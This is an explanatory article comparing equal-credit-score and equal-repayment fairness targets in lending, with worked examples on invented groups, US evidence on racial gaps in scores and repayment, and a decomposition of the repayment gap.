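# Equal credit scores or equal repayment: choosing a group fairness target in lending

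## Credit scores, repayment and the two fairness targets

A group fairness target in lending specifies what should become equal between social groups, such as racial or age groups, for lending to count as fair. Two targets recur in research on the long-run effects of lending. The equal-score target requires the groups to have the same distribution of credit scores, and the equal-repayment target requires them to be equally likely to repay. A population can meet one target and miss the other, even though credit scores are meant to predict repayment.

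### What a credit score predicts

A credit score is a number that a scoring company computes from a person's credit file, the record of loans, bills and debts that credit-reporting agencies keep. The US Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) describes the method. A model builder takes a large sample of files from one date and checks 18 to 24 months later which people have fallen seriously behind on payments. The builder then fits a statistical model that gives points for each relevant feature of a file. The score is the rescaled total of these points. The most common version of Fair Isaac's FICO score runs from 300 to 850, and a higher number means a lower risk.

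Fair Isaac attributes about 35 percent of the FICO score's predictive accuracy to payment history and 30 percent to how much a person owes. Length of credit history accounts for 15 percent, and the types of credit and recent new credit for 10 percent each. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's poster *Understanding credit scores* gives the same breakdown. Credit files do not record race or sex, and generally do not record income or wealth. So two people with the same score may differ a good deal in how well they could keep up payments after losing a job.

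A general-purpose credit score ranks people by the chance that they will become seriously delinquent, usually 90 or more days late, on *any* of their accounts. It does not estimate the chance that they would repay a particular new loan, which can be very different. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), a score of 620, a common cutoff for loans at the best rates, corresponded to an 18 percent default rate on any account but only about 2 percent on an individual new loan. In the Federal Reserve's sample, 28 percent of people had a bad outcome on the any-account measure over 18 months, while 3.4 percent of new accounts went bad under its report's strictest definition of a new account. The rates differ partly because a person with ten accounts has ten chances to fall behind on one, and presumably also because lenders had already turned away many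 of the applicants they thought risky.

Lenders use the score to decide whom to approve and what to charge because people with lower scores fail to repay more often. In Fair Isaac's figures in the Federal Reserve report, about 40 percent of new accounts went bad among people scoring below 520, against less than 1 percent among people scoring 760 or more. There is no universal cutoff, and most lenders also consider other factors. In the US mortgage market, though, a few large buyers of loans set terms that many lenders follow. Fannie Mae's *Loan-Level Price Adjustment Matrix* (2026) lists credit score among the loan features that determine its price adjustments. Fannie Mae's *Lender Letter LL-2026-06* (2026) also keeps minimum scores for manually underwritten loans, which are assessed by a person instead of software. So when two groups have different scores, they also tend to have different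 approval rates and interest rates.

### Notation, with two invented groups

In *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems*, Rateike, Valera and Forré (2024) search for lending rules that lead to a fair state and then preserve it. This section slightly simplifies their notation, using x for a credit score and s for a group. The score distribution μ(x|s) is the share of group s at score x. The repayment curve ℓ(x,s) is the probability that a member of group s with score x repays. The lending policy π(x,s) is the probability that the lender approves that person.

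The table uses two made-up groups and sorts scores into three bands.

| | Low band | Middle band | High band | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score distribution μ, group A | 20% | 30% | 50% | 100% |
| Score distribution μ, group B | 50% | 30% | 20% | 100% |
| Repayment curve ℓ, group A | 50% | 80% | 96% | Q(A) = 82% |
| Repayment curve ℓ, group B | 40% | 70% | 90% | Q(B) = 59% |
| Lending policy π, group A | 0% | 50% | 100% | 65% approved |
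| Lending policy π, group B | 0% | 50% | 100% | 35% approved |

The repayment rate Q(s) is the group's average probability of repaying. To get it, multiply the repayment curve by the share of people in each band and add up:

Q(s) = Σₓ ℓ(x,s) μ(x|s)

For group A that is 0.20 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.96 = 0.82. The repayment gap is the difference between the two groups' rates, here 23 percentage points. The score gap is the difference between their score distributions, here 30 percentage points in the low band, zero in the middle band and 30 in the high band.

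Q(s) covers everyone in the group, including people the lender refuses, while the lender's records cover only the people it approved. Under the policy in the table, 92 percent of group A's borrowers repay and 81 percent of group B's, a gap of 11 points. A policy maker who relied on those records would see less than half of the repayment gap across everyone in the two groups.

Scores also change over time. The transition rule, g, gives the probabilities of these changes after an approval, a refusal, a repayment or a default. If the policy, the repayment curve and the transition rule stay fixed, under fairly mild conditions each group's scores settle into a long-run distribution that stays the same from one round of lending to the next.

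### The two targets side by side

Rateike and colleagues state each target as a limit on a gap, with a tolerance ε that the policy maker chooses:

- Equal-score target: |μ(x|A) − μ(x|B)| ≤ ε at every score x.
- Equal-repayment target: |Q(A) − Q(B)| ≤ ε.

In their version, μ is the long-run distribution, so both targets describe where lending should end up. They call Q "qualification" and the repayment gap "inequity". They introduce the equal-score target to make credit scores more equitable, but warn that it might leave repayment probabilities unequal, depending on how scores and repayment come about. They offer the equal-repayment target for that case.

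The table supports the warning. If group B had group A's score distribution but kept its own repayment curve, the score gap would be zero. Group B's repayment rate would rise from 59 to 74 percent, still 8 points below group A's.

Rateike and colleagues add that neither target guarantees equal access to credit. Access also depends on how the lender uses scores and repayment rates. If a lender set a higher cutoff for group B, the two groups could have identical scores and still be approved for loans at different rates. Both formulas also measure only the gap between the groups, so a policy could satisfy either one by lowering group A's scores or repayment rate to group B's current level.

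### Three things "equal repayment" can mean

Rateike and colleagues say the equal-repayment target is meant to ensure that individuals "have the same payback ability". Their formula is a much weaker condition, because it compares two group averages and does not limit how much people differ within each group. A policy maker could read "equal repayment probabilities" in at least three ways.

Equal group averages, Q(A) = Q(B), is the sense that "equal repayment" has from here on.

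A stricter reading requires equal spreads of individual probabilities, meaning that each probability of repaying is equally common in both groups. Suppose everyone in group C repays with probability 80 percent, while half of group D repays with probability 60 percent and the other half is certain to repay. Both groups average 80 percent, so they meet the equal-repayment target exactly, but their spreads differ. A lender that approves anyone with at least a 75 percent chance of repaying will approve all of group C and half of group D. Equal spreads are a problematic target because the spread depends on how much the lender knows. A lender with only a credit score lumps together people whom a lender with bank statements could tell apart, but the average is the same for both lenders.

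The remaining reading is equal repayment at the same score, ℓ(x,A) = ℓ(x,B) at every x. This condition concerns how the score works, and the groups' averages can still be very unequal. If group B had group A's repayment curve but kept its own score distribution, its repayment rate would be 68 percent, compared with 82 percent for group A. The 14-point gap would remain because more of group B sits in the low band.

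Fairness researchers call this property calibration across groups, meaning that people with the same score repay equally often whatever their group. Hardt and colleagues call it "matching conditional frequencies". Another test, balance, holds when people with the same later repayment record have the same average score in every group. The scores in the table fail this test, because if the bands count as 1, 2 and 3, the people who would repay average 2.46 in group A and 1.97 in group B.

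The lending policy in the table also fails two other fairness criteria. Demographic parity requires equal approval rates across groups, but the policy approves 65 percent of one group and 35 percent of the other. Equal opportunity requires equal approval rates among those who would repay, and here the rates are 73 and 48 percent. Hardt and colleagues proposed equal opportunity partly because a lender can satisfy demographic parity by choosing good risks in one group and approving people carelessly in the other, as long as the approval rates match. Both criteria apply to a lender's decisions about the groups as they are now, whereas the equal-score and equal-repayment targets concern what the groups' scores or repayment should become.

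### The 2003 credit score data

Most simulations of these targets start from the same set of figures, which come from a Federal Reserve study of how credit scoring affects different groups. Congress required the study in the Fair and Accurate Credit Transactions Act of 2003. The Federal Reserve obtained the credit files of 301,536 randomly chosen people as of June 30, 2003, from TransUnion, one of the three national credit-reporting agencies. It then got an update as of December 31, 2004, to see who fell behind over those 18 months. Credit files do not record race, so the Federal Reserve got that information from applications for Social Security cards.

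Almost 80 percent of the sample could be matched to a Social Security record. Before 1981 the application form offered only "White", "Black" and "Other". For people who had applied only before then, the Federal Reserve used a statistical model to estimate who would have chosen Hispanic, Asian or Native American. About 20 percent of the sample had neither of the two commercial scores in the study, mostly because they had too few active accounts. The data are therefore of little use for studying people outside the scoring system, who may be the ones a policy maker worries about most.

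The report converted every score to a rank from 0 to 100, where 50 marks the median person. On TransUnion's own score, the TransRisk score, the Federal Reserve found a mean rank of 54.8 for Asians, 54.0 for non-Hispanic whites, 38.2 for Hispanics and 25.6 for blacks. The 28-rank gap between non-Hispanic whites and blacks does not translate directly into a gap in the chance of repaying. Compared with the whole population at the same score, black people also fell behind more often and recent immigrants less often. The score was therefore not exactly calibrated across groups, which is why ℓ depends on the group s as well as the score x.

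Researchers usually call these figures "the FICO data", which is misleading. The scores in the report are TransRisk, VantageScore (developed jointly by the three agencies) and a score that the Federal Reserve built for the study. Hardt and colleagues presented their analysis as a case study of FICO scores, although they said the numbers were TransRisk scores. Rateike and colleagues also refer to a "FICO loan repayment dataset", which they reduced to four score bands and two racial groups.

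The more serious limitation for long-run questions is that researchers use the data as a snapshot. Hardt and colleagues worked from each group's score distribution, the share of non-defaulters at each score, and the group sizes. Those figures don't show how a person's score changes after a lender approves or denies a loan. Rateike and colleagues acknowledge this and assume a transition rule for scores, as earlier simulations had done. Such simulations start from real data, but their long-run gaps depend on the assumed rule and can be no more reliable than it is.

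The snapshot is also more than 23 years old. It predates the 2008 financial crisis and newer scoring models such as VantageScore 4.0, which Fannie Mae (2026) made broadly available to its lenders in September 2026.

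## Measuring the score gap and the repayment gap

Better evidence on both gaps has become available since the 2003 snapshot. Economists have linked credit files to census and tax records for more than 25 million Americans, and they find that credit scores understate the differences in repayment between groups. A company that sells credit scores reports no such understatement. The two sides disagree mostly because they measured race differently. How to measure race is one of several choices a policy maker has to make before calculating either gap.

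### Groups, population and outcome window

Analysts who compare groups must also decide how to identify each group's members. The Federal Reserve noted in 2007 that federal law generally keeps lenders from asking about race except on mortgage applications. Analysts have therefore used Social Security applications, census answers, or the racial makeup of a person's ZIP code (postal area).

The population measured can be everyone in the group, everyone with a credit file, everyone who applies for a loan, or everyone who gets one. This choice can affect the measured gap more than any statistical refinement. In *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026) list several studies that found gaps of 10 to 60 points between the scores of black and white mortgage applicants, but they found a gap of 98 points in the whole population. People who apply for mortgages tend to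 have high scores, so scores differ less between applicants from the two groups than between the groups as a whole.

The outcome window is the period over which the analyst tracks missed payments. The Federal Reserve used 18 months, and Bakker and colleagues used four years. A longer window includes more missed payments and usually shows a wider gap. If each year 10 percent of the people in one group who have never missed a payment miss their first, and 15 percent in another group do, the gap in the share who have missed a payment is 5 percentage points after one year and 13 after four. A tolerance of 5 points therefore means little unless the policy maker also specifies the window.

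### The distance between two score distributions

If the low, middle and high bands of the invented groups A and B from the previous section have scores of 580, 660 and 740, group A averages 684 and group B averages 636. The difference in means is 48 points.

A second measure compares cumulative shares, meaning the share of each group at or below a given score. In the low band, these are 20 percent for A and 50 percent for B. Through the middle band, they are 50 and 80 percent. The largest difference, here 30 percentage points, is called the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. In lending, it is the largest difference in approval rates that any single cutoff could produce.

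The Wasserstein distance is the average number of points one group's scores would have to move to match the other group's distribution. For B's distribution to match A's, 30 percent of B's members would have to rise 160 points, from the low band to the high band. Averaged over the whole group, that is 0.30 × 160 = 48 points. The distance also equals the area between the two cumulative curves, which is how software usually computes it.

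For A and B, the difference in means and the Wasserstein distance agree. The table adds two pairs of groups for which the three measures disagree. The figures in brackets are the shares in the low, middle and high bands.

| Groups compared | Difference in means | Largest cumulative difference | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (20/30/50) and B (50/30/20) | 48 points | 30 percentage points | 48 points |
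| A (20/30/50) and E (20/60/20) | 24 points | 30 percentage points | 24 points |
| F (50/0/50) and G (0/100/0) | 0 points | 50 percentage points | 80 points |

Groups F and G have the same average score, but a cutoff of 700 would admit half of F and nobody from G. A policy maker who checked only the averages would conclude that the groups met the equal-score target. The cumulative difference ignores how far apart the scores are. It rates B and E as equally far from A, although the people who account for the difference are two bands away in B and only one in E. The Wasserstein distance is probably the best single number for an equal-score target, since it is zero only when the distributions match and its unit is score points. The cumulative difference is worth reporting next to it because it shows how approval rates can differ.

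### From a repayment curve to a repayment rate

To estimate the repayment curve, the analyst records everyone's score at the start of the window and follows them to the end. The analyst then sorts the people in each group into bands by starting score and calculates the share of each band that repaid. The formula for Q(s) turns these shares into a repayment rate.

Each group needs its own curve, even if one group is small. A pooled curve assumes calibration across groups, meaning that a given score corresponds to the same repayment rate in each group. If A and B are equally large, a pooled curve gives repayment rates of 78 and 63 percent, a gap of 15 percentage points, when the true gap is 23.

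If the analyst knows whether each borrower had repaid by the end of the window, they can calculate a group's repayment rate without the curve, as the share of the group that repaid. The curve is still useful for judging whether a given score means the same thing in both groups.

### The two gaps in the United States

Bakker and colleagues used two samples. One is a random 1 percent of people with Social Security numbers who appear in the 2000 or 2010 census. The other covers people born between 1978 and 1985, whom the researchers linked to their parents through tax returns. A credit bureau supplied summary files every four years from June 2004 to June 2020, each with a VantageScore 4.0 credit score. People reported their own race to the Census Bureau. Because the researchers did not draw their samples from the credit bureau's records, they could also count people with no credit file. About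 9 percent had none at age 30, and the share varied little between groups.

The average credit score in 2020 was 746 for Asian people, 719 for white people, 670 for Hispanic people, 641 for American Indians and Alaska Natives, and 621 for black people. The medians for white and black people, 743 and 604, were further apart than the averages because the distributions were lopsided. People whose parents were in the bottom fifth of incomes averaged 630, compared with 740 for the top fifth. Men and women had nearly identical scores.

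The repayment gap is also large. By age 30, 73 percent of black people and 36 percent of white people had been at least 90 days late on some account in the previous four years. If everyone else is counted as having repaid, the repayment rates are 27 and 64 percent, a gap of 37 percentage points. These rates are low because they cover every kind of bill in a credit file. The most common problem was an unpaid phone, television or utility bill that had gone to a debt collector, and far fewer people had fallen behind on a loan or credit card.

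To test calibration, the researchers took people's scores in 2016 and checked who fell at least 90 days behind by 2020. Among people with a score of 650, 47 percent of white people did so and 61 percent of black people. The figures were 52 percent for Hispanic people and 39 percent for Asian people. The same pattern appeared when they grouped people by background:

- **Parental income:** at a score of 650, 54 percent of people from the bottom fifth fell behind, against 43 percent from the top fifth.
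- **Hometown:** 55 percent of people who grew up in the fifth of counties with the worst repayment fell behind, against 43 percent from the fifth with the best.

The score gap is smaller than it would be if scores predicted repayment equally well for every group. Bakker and colleagues estimate that accounting for race in the score would widen the gap between black and white people from about 100 points to about 130, if repayment stayed the same. They got broadly similar results when they built their own prediction from the credit files, which suggests that the problem lies in the information in the files and not in VantageScore's formula.

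The two gaps change differently with age. The score gap between black and white people is already 95 points at 25 and is still 92 at 60. The calibration problem is worst in the early to mid-twenties, when people have begun to miss payments but their credit files are too short for their scores to reflect it. (Blattner and Nelson also connect the problem to thin files, which hold few accounts.) The paper reports that black 25-year-olds are 23 percent more likely to fall behind than white 25-year-olds with the same score. This presumably means 23 percentage points, because the relative difference at a score of 650 is already 30 percent among people in their thirties. The difference shrinks by age 30 and then stays roughly constant. A policy maker who measures calibration only among established borrowers will miss the age at which scores are least reliable.

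### Lower scores for people who pay on time

Black people fare worse than white people on the balance test, which compares the scores of people with the same later repayment record. Bakker and colleagues found that among people with no account 90 days late between 2016 and 2020, black people started with scores 75 points below white people's. Among those who did fall behind, the difference was 39 points.

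Horwich (2026), in *Why do some people pay loans on time?*, reports a stricter test from the July 2025 version of the study, limited to people with spotless records both before and after the score date. At age 25, black people in this group scored over 30 points lower than white people, Hispanic people scored 13 points lower, and Asian people scored 10 points higher. The gap between black and white people shrank by more than half by middle age.

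The 2026 version gives a figure of 16 points for people in their thirties with no late payment between 1997 and 2020, but it is hard to interpret. White people in this group have an average score of 551, below the average of 591 for white people who later fell 90 days behind. One would expect people who never pay late to score far higher. Either the figure is wrong or most people in the group have very little in their credit files.

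The calibration and balance results do not contradict each other. Suppose group B had exactly the same repayment curve as group A, so that the score was perfectly calibrated. The people who go on to repay would still have an average score of 697 in A and 653 in B. Half the people in the low band repay, and B has many more people in that band, so more of B's eventual repayers start with low scores. Horwich cites a proof by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg that no risk score can remove both kinds of bias while the groups' delinquency rates differ. (The exception is a score that predicts perfectly.)

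Calibration is the more useful test for judging an equal-repayment target, because it shows how well the score gap reflects the repayment gap. But the balance result shows that a young black adult who has paid every bill on time is likely to get a lower score than a white adult of the same age with the same record. That is a real disadvantage, because scores affect what lenders offer.

### The dispute over VantageScore 4.0

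VantageScore (2022) announced that version 4.0 gives "unbiased, consistent results across ethnic groups", and VantageScore (2023) called its evidence for equal treatment "conclusive". The company uses "unbiased" to mean calibrated across groups, so it disagrees with Bakker and colleagues about a fact, not about what fairness means.

VantageScore's *Testing Credit Scoring Models for Statistical Bias* (2018) describes the company's method. The company's analysts used census data on each person's ZIP code as a stand-in for ethnicity. They divided people into 17 score bands and, in each band, compared the default rate of the African-American or Hispanic group with the rate for the whole population. They found no statistically significant difference in any band for either credit cards or first mortgages.

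Bakker and colleagues repeated the ZIP-code test on their own data and got the company's result, but they found the gap when they used self-reported race. They conclude that using ZIP codes is the main source of the disagreement.

Part of the reason is dilution. Imagine one ZIP code where 70 percent of residents are black and 30 percent white, and another where the shares are 10 and 90 percent. If everyone with a score of 650 fell behind at the national rate for their race, 57 percent would fall behind in the first ZIP code and 48 percent in the second. A true gap of 14 points between the races would look like a gap of 8 or 9. Dilution alone would still leave a visible gap, so it can't be the whole explanation.

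ZIP codes measure the score gap much better than the repayment gap. Using ZIP codes where more than 60 percent of residents belong to one group, Bakker and colleagues found median scores of 602 for black areas and 737 for white areas, close to the two groups' true medians of 604 and 743. A policy maker could therefore find that a ZIP-code method matches known scores, then use it to measure the repayment gap and get the wrong answer.

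VantageScore's published figures are also less reassuring than its conclusion. A band counted as evidence of bias only if its test statistic exceeded 8.84, whereas the usual threshold for a single comparison is 3.84. The higher threshold is a reasonable guard against false alarms across 17 bands, but it makes the test poor at detecting a modest difference spread over many of them. For the African-American group, the statistics across all bands add up to 37.0 for credit cards and 34.8 for first mortgages, both above the 27.6 needed for significance in a combined test at the same 95 percent level. So even the ZIP-code data contain signs of a difference, although these statistics don't show its size or direction.

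The Federal Reserve's 2007 study, which used Social Security data on race, supports Bakker and colleagues. It reports that black people had higher delinquency at a given score, even after accounting for other personal characteristics, location and an estimate of income. Single people and residents of low-income areas also did worse than their scores implied, while married people and Asians did better. Residents of predominantly black census tracts did worse too, so using location in place of race doesn't always hide the problem.

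In the same study, the Federal Reserve's staff tested whether anything in a credit file predicts repayment only because it stands in for race. They re-estimated their scoring model on people of a single race, and the scores hardly changed. People sometimes cite this result as evidence that credit scores are not racially biased, but a score can pass that test and still be miscalibrated if groups differ in ways that credit files don't capture.

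The Federal Reserve also traced the sources of the 28-point gap between black and white people on the score its staff built. It attributed more than half of the gap to black people more often having files with few accounts or with serious past delinquencies, which the model scored separately. Payment history accounted for 7.7 of the 11.0 points that remained within these categories.

### Refused applicants and selective labels

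The repayment gap in a lender's records can differ widely from the true gap, as it did for groups A and B. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the outcome, or "label", is known only for people whom the decision maker selected. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that a zero gap among approved applicants does not guarantee a zero gap in the population. A lender could bring the measured gap to zero just by approving people with similar repayment prospects from each group.

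The obvious remedy is to train a model on past borrowers and use it to predict how the refused applicants would have done. Valdrighi and colleagues show exactly how errors in these predictions distort the result. Let r be the share of a group that the lender refuses, and let ε be the average amount by which the model overestimates repayment among those people. Then:

measured repayment gap = true repayment gap + (r_A × ε_A − r_B × ε_B)

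In the running example, the lender refuses 35 percent of group A and 65 percent of group B, and the true gap is 23 percentage points. If the model overestimates repayment among refused applicants by 10 points in both groups, the measured gap is 20 points, because the lender relies on the model for more of group B. If it overestimates by 10 points for A and 30 for B, the measured gap is only 7 points. A 30-point error is plausible for a model trained on borrowers, since 81 percent of B's borrowers repay but only 47 percent of its refused applicants would have.

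Valdrighi and colleagues propose splitting the policy maker's tolerance in half, with one half limiting the measured gap and the other limiting the distortion from prediction errors. Nobody can observe those errors directly, so the researchers estimate them from previously approved applicants, giving more weight to those who resemble the people the lender now refuses. This works only if every kind of applicant had some chance of approval in the past. In the running example, the lender approves nobody in the low band, so it has no repayment data on half of group B. Their algorithm, SELLF, therefore favors lending policies that approve some riskier applicants, which gives the model data on them.

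In a simulation used to test SELLF, a borrower's score rises by one step after a repayment, falls by one after a default and doesn't change after a refusal. The test measured equal opportunity as the difference between groups in approval rates among people who would repay. SELLF reduced this difference to 3 percentage points. Four methods that lacked data on the outcomes of refused applicants, and did not correct for this, left differences of 30 to 41 points. However, the lender gained about 60 percent less under SELLF than under a policy that only maximized profit. Starting from 1,000 units of money, it ended with about 1,246 under SELLF and about 1,625 under the profit-maximizing policy.

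The results are weaker for the repayment gap itself, which Valdrighi and colleagues call "qualification parity". Their main test of it simulated admissions to a school program. SELLF left a gap of 12 points, compared with 15 under the policy that ignored fairness, and no method reached the target of 5.

Credit files partly solve the problem because they show how refused applicants handled their other bills. The figures from Bakker and colleagues therefore depend much less on any one lender's decisions. But they measure whether people keep up with their existing accounts, so a policy maker interested in a particular kind of loan would still need some lenders to approve applicants they would normally refuse.

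### Errors that make a gap look closed

The formula that Rateike and colleagues use for the equal-score target compares the groups' shares at each score separately. This suits the four score bands in their data, but on a finer scale the target becomes far too easy to satisfy. If each of the three bands in the running example covers a range of scores, with people spread evenly across it, cutting each band into ten equal parts would reduce the largest difference at any one step from 30 percentage points to 3, even though nobody's score had changed. The cumulative and Wasserstein measures would barely change.

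Small samples can also make a lender appear to meet the target when it doesn't. With 400 people from each group in a score band and repayment rates around 60 percent, the groups' rates have to differ by about 7 percentage points to be significantly different in a standard test. A lender could therefore report "no significant difference" even if the gap is larger than the policy maker's tolerance. It is safer to require the whole confidence interval, the range of gaps consistent with the data, to lie within the tolerance.

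Comparing a group with the whole population, as VantageScore did, also shrinks the gap, because the population includes the group. The gap shrinks by a percentage equal to the group's share of the population, so if the group makes up 40 percent, a 14-point difference from everyone else becomes 8.4 points. The effect is small for small groups, but comparing the groups directly avoids it.

Changes in record keeping can hide missed payments. VantageScore based its 2023 assessment on data from June 2020 to June 2022, when pandemic relief let many borrowers postpone payments and lenders did not report the postponed payments as late. When missed payments go unreported, measured repayment rates rise in every group and the gap between groups can narrow, even if people's ability to pay has not changed. The gap may return when the relief ends.

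The score gap can also shrink because people drop out of the data. Suppose two-fifths of the people in group B's low band stop using credit and lose their scores. Group B's average score then rises from 636 to 650, and its gap with group A falls from 48 points to 34, even though no one's score has gone up. A policy maker can guard against this by following the same people throughout the window and publishing the share of each group that has no score.

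## Why equal scores can leave repayment unequal

A group's repayment rate depends on the distribution of its members' credit scores and on how often they repay at each score. The equal-score target addresses only the distribution. If one group repays less often than another at the same score, giving both groups the same distribution of scores will leave part of the repayment gap, and the size of that part can be calculated with short algebra.

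### Splitting the repayment gap

By definition, the repayment gap between groups A and B is:

Q(A) − Q(B) = Σₓ ℓ(x,A) μ(x|A) − Σₓ ℓ(x,B) μ(x|B)

Now take the repayment rate that B would have with A's score distribution and its own repayment curve, Σₓ ℓ(x,B) μ(x|A). Adding this number to the right-hand side and subtracting it again changes nothing, but it lets the terms pair up differently:

Q(A) − Q(B) = Σₓ ℓ(x,B) [μ(x|A) − μ(x|B)] + Σₓ μ(x|A) [ℓ(x,A) − ℓ(x,B)]

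The score part of the gap is the sum that contains the difference in score distributions, and it is zero when the distributions match. The curve part is the sum that contains the difference in repayment curves, and it is zero when the curves coincide. Economists use the same method, called the Kitagawa or Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, to study pay gaps.

The table uses the same score distributions for the invented groups A and B but new repayment curves, which are 10 percentage points apart in the low and middle bands and 3 points apart in the high band.

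| | Low band | Middle band | High band | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score distribution μ, group A | 20% | 30% | 50% | 100% |
| Score distribution μ, group B | 50% | 30% | 20% | 100% |
| Repayment curve ℓ, group A | 40% | 70% | 95% | Q(A) = 76.5% |
| Repayment curve ℓ, group B | 30% | 60% | 92% | Q(B) = 51.4% |
| Score part of the gap, in points | −9.0 | 0 | +27.6 | 18.6 |
| Curve part of the gap, in points | +2.0 | +3.0 | +1.5 | 6.5 |

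The repayment gap is 25.1 points. If B had A's score distribution and kept its own curve, its repayment rate would rise from 51.4 to 70 percent, and 6.5 points of the gap would remain. (The −9.0 in the low band only reflects that A has fewer people there. The score part makes sense as a total, not band by band.)

The remaining repayment gap is the average distance between the two curves, weighted by the score distribution the groups end up sharing. If A's scores instead fell to match B's, 8.6 points would remain, because fewer people would be in the high band, where the curves are closest.

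The calculation also assumes that people who move up a band would repay as often as the group B members already in it. That depends on what raised their scores.

In real data, differences in repayment among people with the same score can contribute more to the gap between groups than differences in the scores themselves. Bakker and colleagues found a repayment gap of 37 percentage points between black and white Americans who were 23 to 30 years old in 2008, and 21 points of that gap remained among people with the same credit score. The 21-point figure is probably too high for adults in general, because the gap at a score of 650 was 14 points among people in their late thirties and early forties.

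### When the two targets conflict

Suppose that A's curve lies above B's at every score and that both groups have the same score distribution, m(x). The score part is then zero, which leaves:

Q(A) − Q(B) = Σₓ m(x) [ℓ(x,A) − ℓ(x,B)]

Every bracket is positive, and the shares m(x) are never negative and add up to 1. The sum is therefore positive, and A still repays more often than B, so two groups with such curves cannot meet both targets exactly. Because the sum is a weighted average of the brackets, the remaining gap lies between the smallest and largest distances between the curves, which are 3 and 10 points in the example.

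B would need better scores than A to repay as often. Their repayment rates would be equal if 10, 29 and 61 percent of B were in the three bands. If the bands have scores of 580, 660 and 740 as before, B would then average 701 and A 684. A policy maker who had promised both equal scores and equal repayment would have to defend this score gap in B's favor.

Raising B's scores may not equalize repayment either. If everyone in group A were in the high band, A would repay 95 percent of the time. B's repayment rate could not exceed 92 percent however high its scores rose, so the gap could close only if B's curve changed.

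The two targets conflict less if the policy maker accepts small differences on each. Suppose the tolerance is 5 percentage points. Identical scores would still fail the repayment target, because they leave a repayment gap of 6.5 points. But B could meet both targets if it scored slightly better than A, with 15 percent of the group in the low band, 30 percent in the middle and 55 percent in the high band. Its share in each band would then be within 5 points of A's, and its repayment rate of 73.1 percent would be 3.4 points below A's.

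The conflict disappears when the curves coincide. The curve part is then zero whatever the scores are, so equal scores imply equal repayment. This is the case of calibration across groups, in which a policy maker can safely use the equal-score target in place of the equal-repayment target. In their lending example, Rateike and colleagues suggest that repayment may depend on factors such as income, and that one can assume the credit score covers these factors. That is a strong assumption for an actual credit score, because credit files generally contain no income data.

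Two groups with different repayment curves can meet both targets if the curves cross, but this is an unusual case. A group with A's scores and repayment rates of 50, 70 and 91 percent would repay 76.5 percent of the time overall, the same as A. It would repay more often than A in the low band and less often in the high band, and these differences happen to cancel. If both groups' scores improved equally, their overall repayment rates would no longer match.

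### Equal repayment without equal scores or equal access

Equal repayment does not guarantee equal scores, even when both groups have the same curve. Suppose groups M and N both follow A's curve. Everyone in M is in the middle band, so 70 percent of the group repays. In N, 45 percent are in the low band and 55 percent are in the high band, so the repayment rate is 0.45 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.95, which also rounds to 70 percent. The groups meet the equal-repayment target even though they share no score band.

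Their access to credit differs just as sharply. A lender that approves anyone with at least an 80 percent chance of repaying will approve nobody in M and 55 percent of N. If it lowers its cutoff to 60 percent, it will approve everyone in M but still only 55 percent of N.

Which group fares better therefore depends on the lender's costs. A lender that gains $10 on a repaid loan and loses $40 on a default breaks even at a repayment probability of 80 percent. If it loses only $15 on a default, it breaks even at 60 percent. This change can shift the advantage from one group to the other even if M and N stay the same. A policy maker who cares about access would also have to measure approval rates.

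### Resources that credit files leave out

The curve part exists because people with the same credit score can differ in ways that affect repayment. One example is savings, which credit files generally don't record. If members of group A tend to have more savings than members of group B with the same score, A's curve will lie above B's.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence suggests it accounts for less than half of the difference. Bakker and colleagues found that average income over five years explained about a tenth of the 21-point gap between black and white people with the same score. They used much more detailed measures for the full 37-point gap. Each person's place in the income distribution, tracked year by year, explained at most 19 percent of it. Income and wealth together explained 33 percent in a sample of about 7,200 people who had survey data on wealth.

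The researchers regard these figures as upper limits, because people with high incomes tend to have other advantages that also help them repay. Even among people who earned more than $300,000 in all five years, black people were 37 percentage points more likely than white people to fall behind. Yearly data can miss a brief drop in income, and the wealth sample is small, so income and wealth may matter somewhat more than these results suggest, but they would have to matter much more to explain most of the gap.

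Where people grew up seems to matter too. Bakker and colleagues studied people who had moved between counties with their parents as children. The more of their childhood they had spent in a place where people usually repaid, the more likely they were to repay as adults, even among people with similar adult incomes. The researchers could not establish why. They considered family finances, social networks and learned habits as possible explanations, and found that standard measures of financial literacy did not explain the differences. Credit files do not directly record the cause, whatever it is, so two people with the same score can still differ in this respect.

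### Thin credit files

Scores can also be less precise for one group than for another. Blattner and Nelson (2021) studied this in the US mortgage market in *How Costly is Noise?* They linked 2009–2017 TransUnion credit files for 50 million people to property records and to marketing data with names and addresses. They used these records to infer whether a person belonged to a racial or ethnic minority, and they counted the bottom quarter by estimated income as low-income.

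To avoid the selective labels problem, they looked at repayment of other debts instead of mortgage outcomes. They checked whether each applicant, approved or refused, fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan within two years of applying. Among approved applicants, this measure was closely related to default on the mortgage.

They then tested how well VantageScore 3.0 separated people who later fell behind on payments from people who did not. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen person who keeps up with payments has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who falls behind. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 7 percent lower for minority applicants than for other applicants, and 9 percent lower for low-income applicants than for higher-income ones.

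One possible cause was the scoring formula, since one fitted mostly to white, better-off borrowers might predict repayment less accurately for other people. Blattner and Nelson built their own models, some using modern machine learning, from up to 219 features of the credit files. Fitting a separate model to each group or giving the groups equal weight in the training data made virtually no difference to the gap in accuracy.

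The contents of the credit files explained much more of the accuracy gap. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two. Scores were also less accurate for people who had a serious past default and for those who had never had a mortgage. Together, the number and age of accounts, past defaults and the presence of a mortgage explained about half of the gap. The other half was concentrated among people with clean records, whose first default was harder to predict if they belonged to a minority or had a low income. The researchers suspect that less stable incomes are the reason, but their evidence is only suggestive.

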